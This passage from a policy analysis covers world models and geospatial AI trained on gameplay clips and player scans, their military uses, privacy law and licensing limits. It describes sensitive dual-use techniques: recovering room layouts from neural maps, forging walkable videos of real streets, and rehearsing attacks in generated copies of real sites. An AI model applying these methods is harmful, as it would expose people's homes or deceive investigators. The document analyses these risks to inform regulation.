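General Intuition gets its data from its sister company Medal, whose app lets players save and share short clips of their games. Medal had more than 17 million monthly players in September 2026 and was on track for 3 billion uploaded clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, that would be 25 million hours of video a year. OpenAI tried to buy the data but was refused. The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents* puts the offer at $500 million.

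These clips are unusually valuable because they show players' actions. Medal told its users that the models learn from uploaded clips, descriptions such as "Player moved forward" and controller overlays, which display a player's button presses on screen. It said it does not use raw key presses, but Silicon Canals lists button inputs among the training data. The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an overlay shows much the same information as a log of button presses.

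Players can opt out in the app's settings, and Medal says this removes their past data. In its post, Medal promises players better captions and automatic highlight reels, and mentions safer driving and navigation as wider uses. It does not mention military uses, and neither did Niantic when it introduced scanning in 2020. The company has named search-and-rescue drones as an early application, and a drone that can find a survivor in a damaged building could also find a soldier there.

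Google has said much less about the data for its later models. Google DeepMind (2024) described the training material for Genie 2 only as "a large-scale video dataset". People who post videos online can't tell from that description whether theirs were included.

NVIDIA, the chip maker, gave more detail in its 2025 technical paper on Cosmos, a family of world models that other developers can download and adapt. The company started with about 20 million hours of video, some proprietary and some from the open internet, and cut it down to about 100 million short clips. First-person footage made up 8% of the clips, and hands handling objects made up 16%. The paper does not name the websites or the people who filmed. World Labs does not appear to have published the sources for Atlas.

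First-person video of real life is scarcer than game footage, so developers and universities pay or recruit people to record it. Ego4D, a research collection led by Meta and a group of universities, contains 3,670 hours of daily life filmed by 931 people wearing cameras. In 2025 a start-up released 10,000 hours recorded by factory workers. Smart glasses could supply far more. Meta said in 2024 that it may train its AI on pictures that American and Canadian users of its glasses send to its assistant, but not on pictures they don't send. It is not publicly known whether any of these pictures have been used to train a world model. First-person video is much more sensitive than game footage because it shows real homes and workplaces, and people who never wore a camera.

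### Places in general and one place in particular

Niantic Spatial uses the terms "geotypical" and "geospecific" to distinguish most world models from maps. In *Geotypical vs. geospecific world models* (2025), Bobby Parikh, its senior vice president of engineering, calls a model geotypical if it captures how the world usually behaves, such as how laundry folds or liquid pours, and geospecific if it records the layout of a real street or building. He puts Genie 3 and World Labs in the first group, and Google Maps and Niantic Spatial in the second. The same videos and scans can be used to train either kind.

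Parikh's example is a humanoid robot in a factory. It needs geotypical training to handle objects and geospecific data on where the walls and machines should be. It can compare its camera's view with that stored layout to detect changes, such as a person in its path.

A geotypical model could help train a drone to fly through any doorway, but it can't show where a particular doorway is. A geospecific model can, and its scans also reveal something about the place and perhaps about the person who filmed it.

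Parikh guessed in November 2025 that the two kinds of model would keep developing separately, though he said research might bridge the gap. Google connected them in a product in May 2026. Rivas, Herbert and Segaran (2026) announced in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* that users could pick a place in the United States and have Genie generate a world that starts from Google's street photographs. They suggested that AI agents and robots could practise in such worlds. The system draws on 280 billion Street View images, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*.

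So far, only the starting location in Project Genie is tied to the photographs, and the user can then, for example, put the Golden Gate Bridge under the sea. Jonathan Herbert of Google Maps said the system cannot yet make faithful reconstructions, according to Ground News' *Google's interactive world builder, Project Genie, will drop you in real places*. He considered it a bigger advance that the surroundings stay the same when a user turns full circle.

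Niantic Spatial is moving from mapping toward world models, and wants its model to fill the gaps in its scans. Hayden predicted in January that the most capable systems would combine world models, language models and maps. A combined system would carry the risks of both geospatial and world models.

### Training robots and drones

Training AI pilots in simulation already works well. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a drone controller trained in simulation, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They used about 50 seconds of real flight data to correct the simulator. Swift trained in a conventional physics-based simulator, without consumer video, and raced on a course it already had a map of. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, also trained AI pilots in simulation and began flying them in a modified F-16 in December 2022.

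An army doesn't need game clips to teach a drone to fly. World models might be more useful for simulating cluttered places with other people in them, which are hard to program by hand. Waymo, the self-driving car company, uses a model built on Genie 3 to practise rare situations such as tornadoes, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). A drone maker could generate smoke-filled stairwells in the same way.

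The best measurements of learning from video come from robots that handle objects. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model that predicts the next stretch of video and the robot's movements together. On real robots, it was more than twice as good at new tasks and in new surroundings as the best models that go straight from pictures and instructions to movements. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, without movement data, improved its results on unseen tasks by more than 42%. This gain is relative, so a robot that had completed 40% of a task would now complete about 57%. The model could also adapt to a new type of robot with 30 minutes of practice data.

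This small comparison, with and without the extra video, is the kind of test that nobody has published for player scans. It suggests that video of people doing things can improve a machine even when no one recorded their exact movements. But DreamZero updates its actions seven times a second, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover almost 3 metres between updates. A small drone could also hardly carry the processors needed for a model of that size.

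DreamZero learned from real robots, and training on simulated data alone is newer. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (June 2026) wrote that nobody had previously shown a model of this type moving from simulation to handling real objects. They took Cosmos Policy, a version of NVIDIA's video model adapted to control robots, trained it in simulated environments, and then ran it on a real robot.

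The most direct evidence about game clips comes from General Intuition, which adapted a model trained on them to a four-legged robot using eight minutes of real data, i-SCOOP reports. According to Silicon Canals, the robot walked through an office among moving people using only its front camera. The short adaptation time is impressive, but one demonstration can't show how often the robot fails, or how well it would have done with the same eight minutes of data and no game clips. i-SCOOP says the company has also tested its models on drones.

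Models trained on game clips can also learn some habits that don't suit real machines. Players save their most exciting moments, so rare events are common in the data and routine movement is scarce. Characters in shooting games can come back to life, so players take risks that a commander wouldn't want an expensive machine to copy. For now, game clips probably matter less to military drones than cheap cameras and processors do. That could change if more tests like DreamZero's show large gains in flight.

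### Rehearsing in a copy of a real site

The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* reports that Bilawal Sidhu, who tried the Street View feature in May, walked through a generated White House based on indoor photographs. Such a simulation could help someone rehearse an attack on a public building, but the article also describes soft textures and unstable geometry, which are serious flaws for a rehearsal.

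Small errors in geometry can reverse the answer to a practical question, such as whether somebody at a window can see into a courtyard. Suppose a person whose eyes are 1.7 metres above the ground stands 10 metres from a wall 2.5 metres high. On the far side, 50 metres from the person, is a building. The lowest point the person can see on it is:

1.7 + (2.5 − 1.7) × 50 / 10 = 5.7 metres

From a given position, a wall 2.5 metres high might hide a window 4.5 metres up. If the generated copy makes the wall 2 metres high, the lowest visible point drops to 3.2 metres and the window appears to be in view. An error of half a metre could lead an attacker to avoid a safe route or to walk into the open believing that nobody can see him. Hayden lists line-of-sight analysis among the planned uses of Niantic Spatial's model, which is at least meant to be based on measurements of the real wall.

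A generated world also can't contain more true information about a building than the pictures it was made from. Anyone can view the indoor Street View photographs of the White House for free, and the model adds a sense of moving through them and guesses about what they leave out. At present, these additions would help only a little in planning an attack.

Armies have long rehearsed in simulated places. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Gaming the Battlefield* describes how the American military's use of video games grew into simulations that train people for real missions. Virtual Battlespace, a training program used by several NATO armies, developed from a commercial shooting game. The US Army has been building One World Terrain, a collection of 3D terrain for its simulators. A guest on a podcast from the defence publisher Janes described using synthetic environments to run war games,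 test equipment before deployment and simulate the same decision thousands of times. These systems use measured terrain and fixed rules, so the landscape stays the same when a soldier looks away and back.

World models are better suited to general training, where a plausible place will do. heise online's *Genie 3* mentions virtual firefighting and disaster exercises. A fire crew may learn more from practising in 50 invented buildings than from practising 50 times in the same building, and so could an infantry squad. Generated worlds could make this variety much cheaper for an army, a police force or an armed group that can't afford a professional simulator. Jackson reported in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* that Genie 3 supports only a few minutes of interaction, which limits this use.

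### False pictures of real places

Someone who wants to deceive people about a place can use what a world model invents without changing it. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre that works on verifying digital records, looked at several tools that turn a flat picture into a world the user can walk through. In February, none of them attached provenance metadata, which records how a file was made. A person could film a walk through a generated scene and post it, and nothing in the file would help a journalist tell it from footage of a real place.

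Faked images of places predate world models. In 2015 Bellingcat concluded that Russia's defence ministry had altered satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down passenger flight MH17. In 2021 researchers led by Bo Zhao of the University of Washington used AI to generate fake satellite images of a Tacoma neighbourhood with the buildings and greenery of Seattle or Beijing. World models add movement and multiple viewpoints, so a forger can also fake the second angle that investigators often look for when checking a suspicious picture.

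Forged scenes still contain errors that can reveal them. Jackson reported that Genie 3 could not produce legible writing unless the user spelled it out in the prompt, so a shop sign may expose a forgery. Drift can also expose one if a building has changed when the camera returns to it. These clues are likely to become rarer. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind in November opened Genie 4 to subscribers, and Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the model's worlds as photorealistic.

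Fake videos are harder to detect when they are made from real street photographs. An investigator checks whether a video comes from a certain street by comparing its buildings with Street View, and a forger can now start from those same images. A positioning system would be no better at catching such a fake. It would reject a street with invented buildings because too few details would match its map, but if the forger kept the real buildings and added only a burning car, the system could match the windows and doorways and report the correct address.

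## Whether rules on consent and data origin can work

Rules on consent and data origin work only if somebody can connect a trained model to the data behind it. A regulator who suspects misuse needs evidence that certain scans were used in training, and a player who withdraws a scan needs the company to be able to remove its effect from the model. Niantic Spatial told Kotaku that its models do not copy player scans or provide access to them. Van den Hoven told Trouw, according to NL Times, that such models no longer contain traceable original data. Published research only partly supports each claim. If both were right, regulators could do little once training had ended.

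### Rebuilding a place from its map

Point clouds, the older kind of map, can reveal what a place looks like. Software can project the points into the view of an imaginary camera, and a neural network can turn the stored descriptions of their appearance back into a picture. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (2019) was an early demonstration of this. *Can we make NeRF-based visual localization privacy-preserving?* (2025) notes that such pictures can be detailed and recognisable. Researchers tried to protect the maps by replacing each point with a line through it in a random direction, which still lets software locate a camera. Other researchers recovered the points from where the lines crowd together.

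*Seeing Through the Weights* (2026) showed that an attacker can recover the shape of a place from a neural map without having images of that place. Niantic's researchers had considered neural maps safer because they thought an attacker would need such images as well as the map. Nasypanyi, Cho and colleagues fed a neural map ordinary photographs unrelated to the place. The network had learned only to output coordinates inside that place, so even its wrong coordinates tended to land on real surfaces. For indoor scenes, they divided the space into cubes 2 centimetres wide, counted how many coordinates fell in each, and kept the cubes where coordinates landed repeatedly.

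An attacker with more access can get better results by adding slight noise to the numerical description of an image patch and discarding the answer if it changes sharply, because answers based on the training images tend to remain stable. An attacker who holds the whole map can also adjust the descriptions until the answers become stable.

The researchers scored the results with a measure that combines two shares:

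F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of rebuilt points that lie within a set distance of the reference geometry, and R is the share of the reference geometry that has a rebuilt point within that distance. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. These are the averages for neural maps of the 7Scenes rooms:

| What the attacker can use | Score at 2 cm | Score at 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 3D coordinates the map returns | 62.3% | 82.8% |
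| The public part of the network as well | 70.6% | 89.6% |
| The whole map | 77.3% | 94.2% |

The scores compare the extracted geometry with the geometry that each map produced for its own training images, so they measure how much of what the map learned an attacker can extract. What the map learned may differ from the real room. An attacker with the public part of the network or the whole map could get a good result from a few hundred photographs. At the outdoor landmarks in Cambridge, which resemble player scans more closely, the score with the whole map was 59.0% at 10 centimetres and 85.9% at 30 centimetres. ACE-G, which uses one large shared network, leaked less, scoring 25.7% and 63.3%.

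Nasypanyi and colleagues also produced pictures from the stolen geometry, but these were crude. Their best average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 15.32 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 17% of the full brightness range. The network they attacked works on greyscale images, so the colours are guesses based on other rooms. A viewer could still recognise the layout and large objects.

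Niantic Spatial is right that a neural map is not a copy of the videos, and nobody has shown how to play the videos back from one. Its claim that the model cannot be used to access the scans is too strong, because an attacker can recover much of what the scans showed about the place. This hardly matters for a fountain in a public square, but for De Hingh's flat, an attacker could learn the floor plan and the position of the furniture.

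Niantic Spatial can limit the leak by keeping its maps on its own servers and returning only a camera pose, meaning the camera's position and orientation. Nasypanyi and colleagues have not yet tested this setup. *Privacy-Preserving Representations Are Not Enough* (Chelani, Sattler and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack that needed only poses. The researchers sent internet pictures of objects to a positioning service. When the service returned a pose for a picture, the pose suggested that the scene contained a similar object and where it was. This reveals much less than a full reconstruction.

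Military use makes server-side protection harder. A soldier or a drone in a jammed area may have no connection to a server, so the map has to be on the device. An enemy who captured the device could then attack the whole map.

### Tracing a model to its scans

Van den Hoven's claim that the original data can no longer be traced does not hold for the 50 million separate neural maps. Apart from the general part of the network, a map of a fountain is built from scans of that fountain, and any company that keeps ordinary records could list them.

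His claim is much more plausible for a shared model. The usual test, membership inference, checks whether a model makes an unusually small error on a particular example, which suggests that the example was in its training data. The test works poorly on large models, which are trained on each example only a few times. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that such tests do little better than guessing as training sets grow.

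Dataset inference pools this weak evidence across many examples. An investigator calculates a score for each example in the suspect collection and for each in a similar collection that the model has never seen, then compares the averages. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes the comparison as Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

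Here m is the average score in each collection, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of examples. At the 1% level, t must exceed about 2.33 when the collections are large.

Suppose that a model's scores on images from player scans are, on average, only 0.05 standard deviations better than its scores on unseen images. An investigator guessing whether a single image came from the scans would be right about 51% of the time. With 100 images in each collection, the t-statistic is about 0.35, too small to distinguish the collections. With 10,000 in each, it is about 3.5, which is strong evidence that the model trained on the scans.

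The test fails if the two collections differ in other ways. Scans from 2025 would be a poor comparison for scans from 2021 because phones and seasons differ, and a model may perform better on one set for that reason alone. Niantic Spatial is best placed to supply a fair comparison, since it holds the original scans. An outside investigator would need its cooperation or a court order.

Researchers have built such tests for generators of text, images and audio, but a positioning model would need its own version. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that robot-control models can reveal their training data through the movements they generate. Generative models can leak data more directly. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), language models and image generators can reproduce training examples when sampled repeatedly. That risk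 would become relevant to Niantic Spatial if its Large Geospatial Model learned to generate images of places it hadn't seen, such as the back of a church.

Even a successful test would show only that a model was trained on the scans. Measuring how much they improved the model would require comparing it with a version trained without them. Since Niantic Spatial has already admitted training on ground scans, a regulator could skip the test and ask the company which models it trained on them.

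### Taking a scan out again

The company can easily remove a scan from a separate neural map by deleting the scan and retraining the map on the rest, which takes about five minutes with the published method. If withdrawals affected 1% of the 50 million maps, retraining them would take about 42,000 hours of computing, or under two days on 1,000 graphics processors.

No part of a shared model belongs to one scan, so the only certain way to remove a scan's influence is to train the model again without it, and a company will not do that for every player who changes her mind. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the data into groups, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With 20 groups, withdrawing one scan means retraining a twentieth of the system, but each model learns from less data, which can make it worse. Methods that need less computation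 adjust the finished model until it performs badly on the withdrawn data, but they do not guarantee that the data's influence has gone.

It is also hard to check whether such a method has worked. The natural test is membership inference, which already fails on single examples in large models, so a player could not tell whether the company had removed her scan or only claimed to. Deleting a whole model is much easier to verify, and some American orders have required it.

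### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, includes purpose limitation, the principle that a company may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging compatibility. Applied to player scans and military navigation, they give a mixed result:

| Factor | Player scans and military navigation |
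|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both need a 3D map, but one places virtual creatures and the other guides soldiers or drones |
| Setting in which people gave the data | A game, where players expected better augmented reality |
| Nature of the data | Mostly public landmarks, with the phone's position and movement, and some private homes |
| Consequences for the people concerned | Small for most players, larger for anyone who filmed a home |
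| Safeguards | Blurred faces and number plates, and no link to player accounts |

The first two factors count against Niantic Spatial, and the last two count mostly in its favour. But the test is meant mainly for data that a company collected on a basis other than consent. European regulators generally expect a company that relied on consent to ask again before it uses the data for a new purpose.

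Niantic's *Privacy Policy* (2023) listed scanning among the uses of personal data that required consent, and said the purpose was to create new augmented-reality experiences for its users. If the scans were still personal data when Niantic Spatial trained a model for military customers, the company would have a weak case that this consent covered the training. Niantic Spatial's policy (2025) still gave the same purpose for scans made in its own games, while the company was advertising to special operations forces.

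Niantic's best defence is that the scans had stopped being personal data, since the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. In 2020 it told players that it neither collected nor stored personal data in connection with the videos. But on its own help page, it explained that each scan included the time, the location, the phone's movement and some details of the device, and that it anonymised the videos after they reached its servers. Faces and number plates therefore arrived unblurred. The 2023 policy, which asked for consent, also implicitly treated the uploads as personal data.

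Whether the scans later became anonymous depends on what the company kept. A blurred video of a fountain with no account attached is probably anonymous, but a video of a flat with its exact position can still be traced to whoever lives there.

For recordings from other companies' games, Niantic Spatial claimed to hold only "pseudonymized" data, meaning that someone else kept the identifiers needed to name a person directly. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The same video could therefore be personal data for the games company but fall outside the GDPR for Niantic Spatial.

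Breaking the link to player accounts also makes it harder for players to use their rights. Under Article 11, a company that cannot identify a person in its data does not have to answer a deletion request unless the person supplies enough information to find their data. A player who remembers filming a certain mural on a certain afternoon might manage that, but few are likely to have kept such records.

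### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, accepted in *Opinion 28/2024* that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even when the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person concerned, there is an insignificant chance that somebody could extract their data directly or obtain it through queries. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

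Authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and one that anybody can download may need tougher tests than one that only employees can reach. A map installed on a soldier's headset falls between these two cases. Authorities should consider evidence such as the attack by Nasypanyi and colleagues, because it needs only public tools and unrelated photographs. But the attack recovers walls and furniture, not names. A neural map of a public fountain would probably count as anonymous, but a map of De Hingh's flat might not, because the layout of a home at a known address is information about the person who lives there.

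The opinion also covers what happens when a developer trained a model unlawfully, and distinguishes three situations.

If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, authorities have to decide whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. This would apply to Niantic Spatial if it inherited Niantic's breach and its maps included private homes.

If another company uses such a model, authorities should ask whether it made an appropriate check that the developer had not broken the law. Vantor or a drone maker would then need to ask where the scans came from, and would find it hard to excuse not knowing after a ruling against the developer.

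If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and an earlier breach should not affect later use. This is the most likely result for most of Niantic Spatial's models. An authority could fine the company for misusing the scans but still have no basis under the GDPR to stop an army from using the finished model for navigation.

The law may soon become more permissive. EU member states' governments agreed their position on a package of amendments on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The privacy group noyb wrote that the new Article 88bis would presume a company's interest in using personal data for AI to be legitimate, so the company would not need consent (*EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies*, 2026). People could still object in specific cases. noyb, which campaigns against the change, calls the safeguards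 empty. White reported that the governments would keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

The governments must still negotiate the text with the European Parliament, so the current rules apply for now. If the article became law as noyb describes it, a company like Niantic could train on identifiable scans without asking for consent. Players could still argue that military use violated purpose limitation, a separate requirement from having a legal basis, but they would lose their simplest argument, that they had not consented.

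### What disclosure laws would reveal

Some newer laws require developers to publish what they trained on. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. The Commission's template has a section for data taken from users of the provider's own services, where player scans would belong.

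Niantic Spatial's positioning model probably falls outside this disclosure duty. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Niantic Spatial's model returns a camera's position and generates none of these. A world model that turns text into video could qualify, so the makers of game-trained world models may have to disclose more than a company that sells positioning to armies.

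The Act also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It covers a system that serves both delivery robots and soldiers but not a separate version for soldiers, so the supplier can choose which product the rules cover.

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training datasets. The summary must list the sources or owners, the kinds of data and the collection period, and state whether the data includes personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own, and the AI company xAI has challenged it in court.

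Niantic Spatial has its head office in San Francisco, but the law covers only systems that generate synthetic content resembling their training data, and a camera position is not such content. Software that generates the unfilmed side of a building would fit the definition better, if the company offered it to the public.

The law exempts systems developed for defence and made available only to a federal agency, along with systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace. As under the AI Act, a company that built a separate edition for the US Army could leave that edition out of its disclosures.

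Even with full disclosure, players would have learned little about what worried them. Both laws cover the data used to build a model, but neither requires a developer to name its customers. A complete summary might have listed "user videos of public landmarks, 2020 to 2025" without mentioning Vantor.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than any disclosure law by ordering companies to destroy models. The closest precedent is its case against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. In 2019 NBC News reported that the company had used the photos to develop face recognition and had offered the technology to police forces and the military. The FTC accused Everalbum of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete the models it had developed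 with users' photos.

Such orders do not depend on tracing each example. A 2022 order against the weight-loss company WW covered models developed "in whole or in part" with data it had improperly collected from children. Wording like that avoids van den Hoven's difficulty. Any use of the scans is enough, so nobody has to show which parameters came from them or whether the model would have worked without them.

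The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban is not limited to personal data, so it could cover even the fountain videos that European privacy law leaves out. However, the FTC would have to show that the company deceived players or treated them unfairly. In 2020 Niantic gave a purpose for the videos but did not promise to use them only for that. The FTC could argue that players reasonably understood the stated purpose as a limit and would have wanted to know about customers in defence. PocketGamer.biz reports that players accepted a perpetual licence, which Niantic Spatial would cite in reply.

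The FTC would have a stronger case if the company had quietly broadened its terms and applied them to old videos. FTC staff warned in February 2024 that doing this to allow AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

The FTC now looks unlikely to order a defence supplier to delete a model. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC withdrew one against Rytr, a maker of AI writing software, though that order had not required the deletion of a model. Any deletion order would bind only the company, so an army that already had the maps could keep using them.

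### Company sales and unread terms

Niantic's 2023 policy described information about users as "a business asset" that would pass to a buyer if the company were sold, and Niantic Spatial later used the same words. Under the GDPR, a buyer of personal data also takes on the limits attached to it, but anonymous data has no such limits. The 2023 policy applied only to personal data, so players could not learn from it what the company might do with their videos once it had anonymised them.

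Players could have read all this, but hardly anyone reads such documents closely. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 98% missed clauses saying the network would share their data with the National Security Agency and take their first-born child as payment.

Reading privacy notices carefully doesn't always help. When the games company changed its name, Scopely Explore told players there were "no changes to how we use or share data", although its new policy had dropped the paragraph about sending scans to a third party. A player who trusted the notice would have had no reason to check the policy for changes.

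### Records, separate consent and binding promises

Khlaaf and colleagues' remedy, removing personal data before training, would protect people like De Hingh. For everyone else, it would backfire under European law, because the more thoroughly a company anonymises its scans, the sooner they fall outside the GDPR and its purpose limitation rule. A company that wants to sell to armies therefore has a good reason to blur faces well, which does nothing for players who object to the sale.

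A second remedy is a provenance record that passes from company to company with the model. Storage is not an obstacle, since at 100 bytes per entry, a record of 300 million scans would take up 30 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the space Niantic's neural maps need. But the information to put in the record is usually missing. In *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, Subramanian and Jain (2026) review 52 sources on AI that works with geographic data and cite a finding that most public geographic datasets lack adequate information on origin and consent. They describe proposals for tracing data from collection to disposal, but know of no working geographic system that has tested the main ones together.

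Such a record would also have to avoid revealing who was where. For each scan, a company could store the place, the date, the permitted uses and a random code, and give the player the same code. The player could later use the code to withdraw the scan without giving a name. Niantic could have done this in 2020 and still kept its promise not to link scans to accounts.

A buyer has to trust that a supplier's record of its training data is complete, though dataset inference offers a partial check. If a supplier claims that it trained a model without player scans, an auditor who holds some of those scans can test whether the model does unusually well on them. A clear positive result would show that the record is false, but a negative result would not prove it true, because the test might be too weak.

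Separate consent for defence use would answer the players' complaint most directly. The upload screen would have a second box, empty by default, and a company would build its military maps only from scans whose makers had ticked it. If each place has 25 scans, a usable map needs five, and 10% of players agree independently of one another, only about one place in ten would have enough scans for a military map. A shared model would be less affected, because it can learn from scans of many places, and 10% of 300 million scans is still 30 million.

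The consent box would need careful wording, because "defence" covers flood relief by soldiers, Coast Guard training and drone strikes, and a player might accept some of these and refuse others. Players also cannot consent for other people who appear in the picture or whose homes do. Scans made before the box existed would have to be excluded, including everything Niantic has collected since 2020.

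Lawmakers could instead hold a company to the purpose it states when it collects data from the public, whether or not the law counts the data as personal. Any buyer would be bound by the same purpose, and using the data for anything else would require asking people again. This rule would cover the fountain videos without a dispute over anonymity, and regulators could enforce it by having the models concerned deleted. A strict version would also have kept the scans from Coco's delivery robots, which are as unrelated to the game as military drones are, and from some academic research. Lawmakers could exempt some uses, but companies would then lobby to have theirs exempted.

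## Whether limits on release and tests before release can work

Rules on data bind the company that collected it, but most people who could misuse a model only download the finished model or pay to use it. Developers have tried to limit these users by setting licence terms, withholding a model's weights (its parameters), running the model only on their own servers, and turning some customers away. The US government has also restricted exports of one kind of software for analysing geospatial imagery. All these limits depend on somebody noticing a breach and on the user having no easy substitute.

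### Licences that forbid military use

In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released OlmoEarth, a family of geospatial foundation models trained on satellite images. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the models but restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry uses (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, *OlmoEarth*, 2025). Ai2 made the models for conservation groups and aid organisations, which use them to map mangroves, crops and wildfire risk.

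Ai2 can enforce its licence more easily against a mining company, which has assets and can be sued, than against an army. If the US government uses a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can claim money but cannot get a court order to stop the use. Foreign states have broad immunity in American courts. Courts have also not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

Ai2 would also struggle to notice a breach, because it can count downloads but can't see what people do with the files. The smallest version was downloaded 3,590 times in one month, according to Ai2's *OlmoEarth v1 Nano*. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama, Meta's language model, for military use, although Meta's terms forbade it. Meta called the use unauthorised but had no way to take the model back. Reuters learned of it from papers the researchers had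 published, and an army that kept its work secret would leave no such papers.

Substitutes for OlmoEarth are easy to find. Herzog and colleagues compared it with 12 other foundation models, and several of their tests involve ships, the most plausible military target at OlmoEarth's resolution of 10 metres per pixel. A tank fills about a quarter of a pixel, while a warship 150 metres long and 20 metres wide covers about 30 pixels. The detection scores below account for both missed ships and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

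| Task | OlmoEarth Base | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ships in radar images | 79.2 | 79.9 (Clay) |
| Finding ships in Sentinel-2 images | 78.8 | 77.6 (Satlas) |
| Finding ships in Landsat images | 75.4 | 74.9 (Panopticon) |
| Naming the type of ship, % correct | 74.6 | 73.0 (Galileo) |

A navy that obeyed the licence would lose less than two points on any of these tasks and gain slightly with radar. Clay's licence permits military use.

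An army could also train its own version. Ai2 offers the training data under CC BY 4.0, which permits any use with credit, although Herzog and colleagues describe the model's licence as covering the datasets too. Their paper sets out the method in detail. Training the Base model took 2,989 hours on one H100, a common AI processor, so eight of them would finish in about 16 days. Assuming a rent of $3 an hour for each processor, this would cost about $9,000.

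The term "defence-related" also causes problems for civilian uses. Ai2's *OlmoEarth* (2025) lists maritime safety and fisheries enforcement among the uses of its ship detection. In many countries the navy or an armed coast guard does that work, so a strict reading of the term would exclude some of the people Ai2 wants to help.

Meta's terms for DINOv3, a general-purpose image network released in August 2025, forbid activities subject to American arms-export rules and uses that trade controls prohibit. They give military and warfare purposes, espionage and weapons as examples. A defence company could argue that this wording covers only military uses that trade law already forbids, and so would not restrict most work for the US Army. Meta trained one version of DINOv3 on satellite images from Maxar, a company now called Vantor that sells to armies.

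DINOv3 also has a close substitute in its predecessor, DINOv2, which Meta released under a licence that allows any use. DINOv2 accounts for most of the gain in Niantic's ACE-G, so an army that wanted to build similar street-level positioning would not need DINOv3.

Licences still have some effect. A large defence contractor employs lawyers who read them, and it would rather use Clay than risk a lawsuit. But licences restrain law-abiding buyers most, and their owners can change them. Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Ai2 has also relaxed some of its terms. An earlier licence, the *ImpACT License Low Risk*, required users to pass its restrictions on to anyone they gave the material to. A forum post, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, notes that Ai2 later moved its text dataset Dolma from an ImpACT licence to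 a permissive one. Ai2 has kept the restrictions on OlmoEarth, releasing the 2026 version under the same licence.

Sahoo and colleagues use a small model of competition to explain why voluntary limits stay weak. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint r, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), to maximise:

U = β(1 − r)r̄ + γr − κr²

Here r̄ is the average restraint of its competitors, β is the advantage of taking military work that others refuse, γ is the reward in reputation, and κ is the cost of restraint. If all organisations are alike, they settle at:

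r* = γ / (2κ + β)

With the assumed default values γ = 0.3, κ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, restraint settles at 0.15. If β is zero, so that nobody gains from a competitor's refusal, restraint rises only to 0.25. Most of the shortfall comes from the assumed cost of restraint and its small reward, and much less comes from competition.

### What withholding PIGEON achieved

Some developers publish a paper but withhold the model weights. PIGEON, an image geolocation system from Stanford University, is a useful test of this approach because enough time has passed to see what followed. *PIGEON* (Haas et al., 2024) describes two models, one for Street View scenes and one, called PIGEOTTO, for ordinary photographs. The team decided not to release the weights and to share the code only for academic validation. In a December 2023 report carried by Louisville Public Media (2023), the students who built the system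 said they made this decision because of privacy risks.

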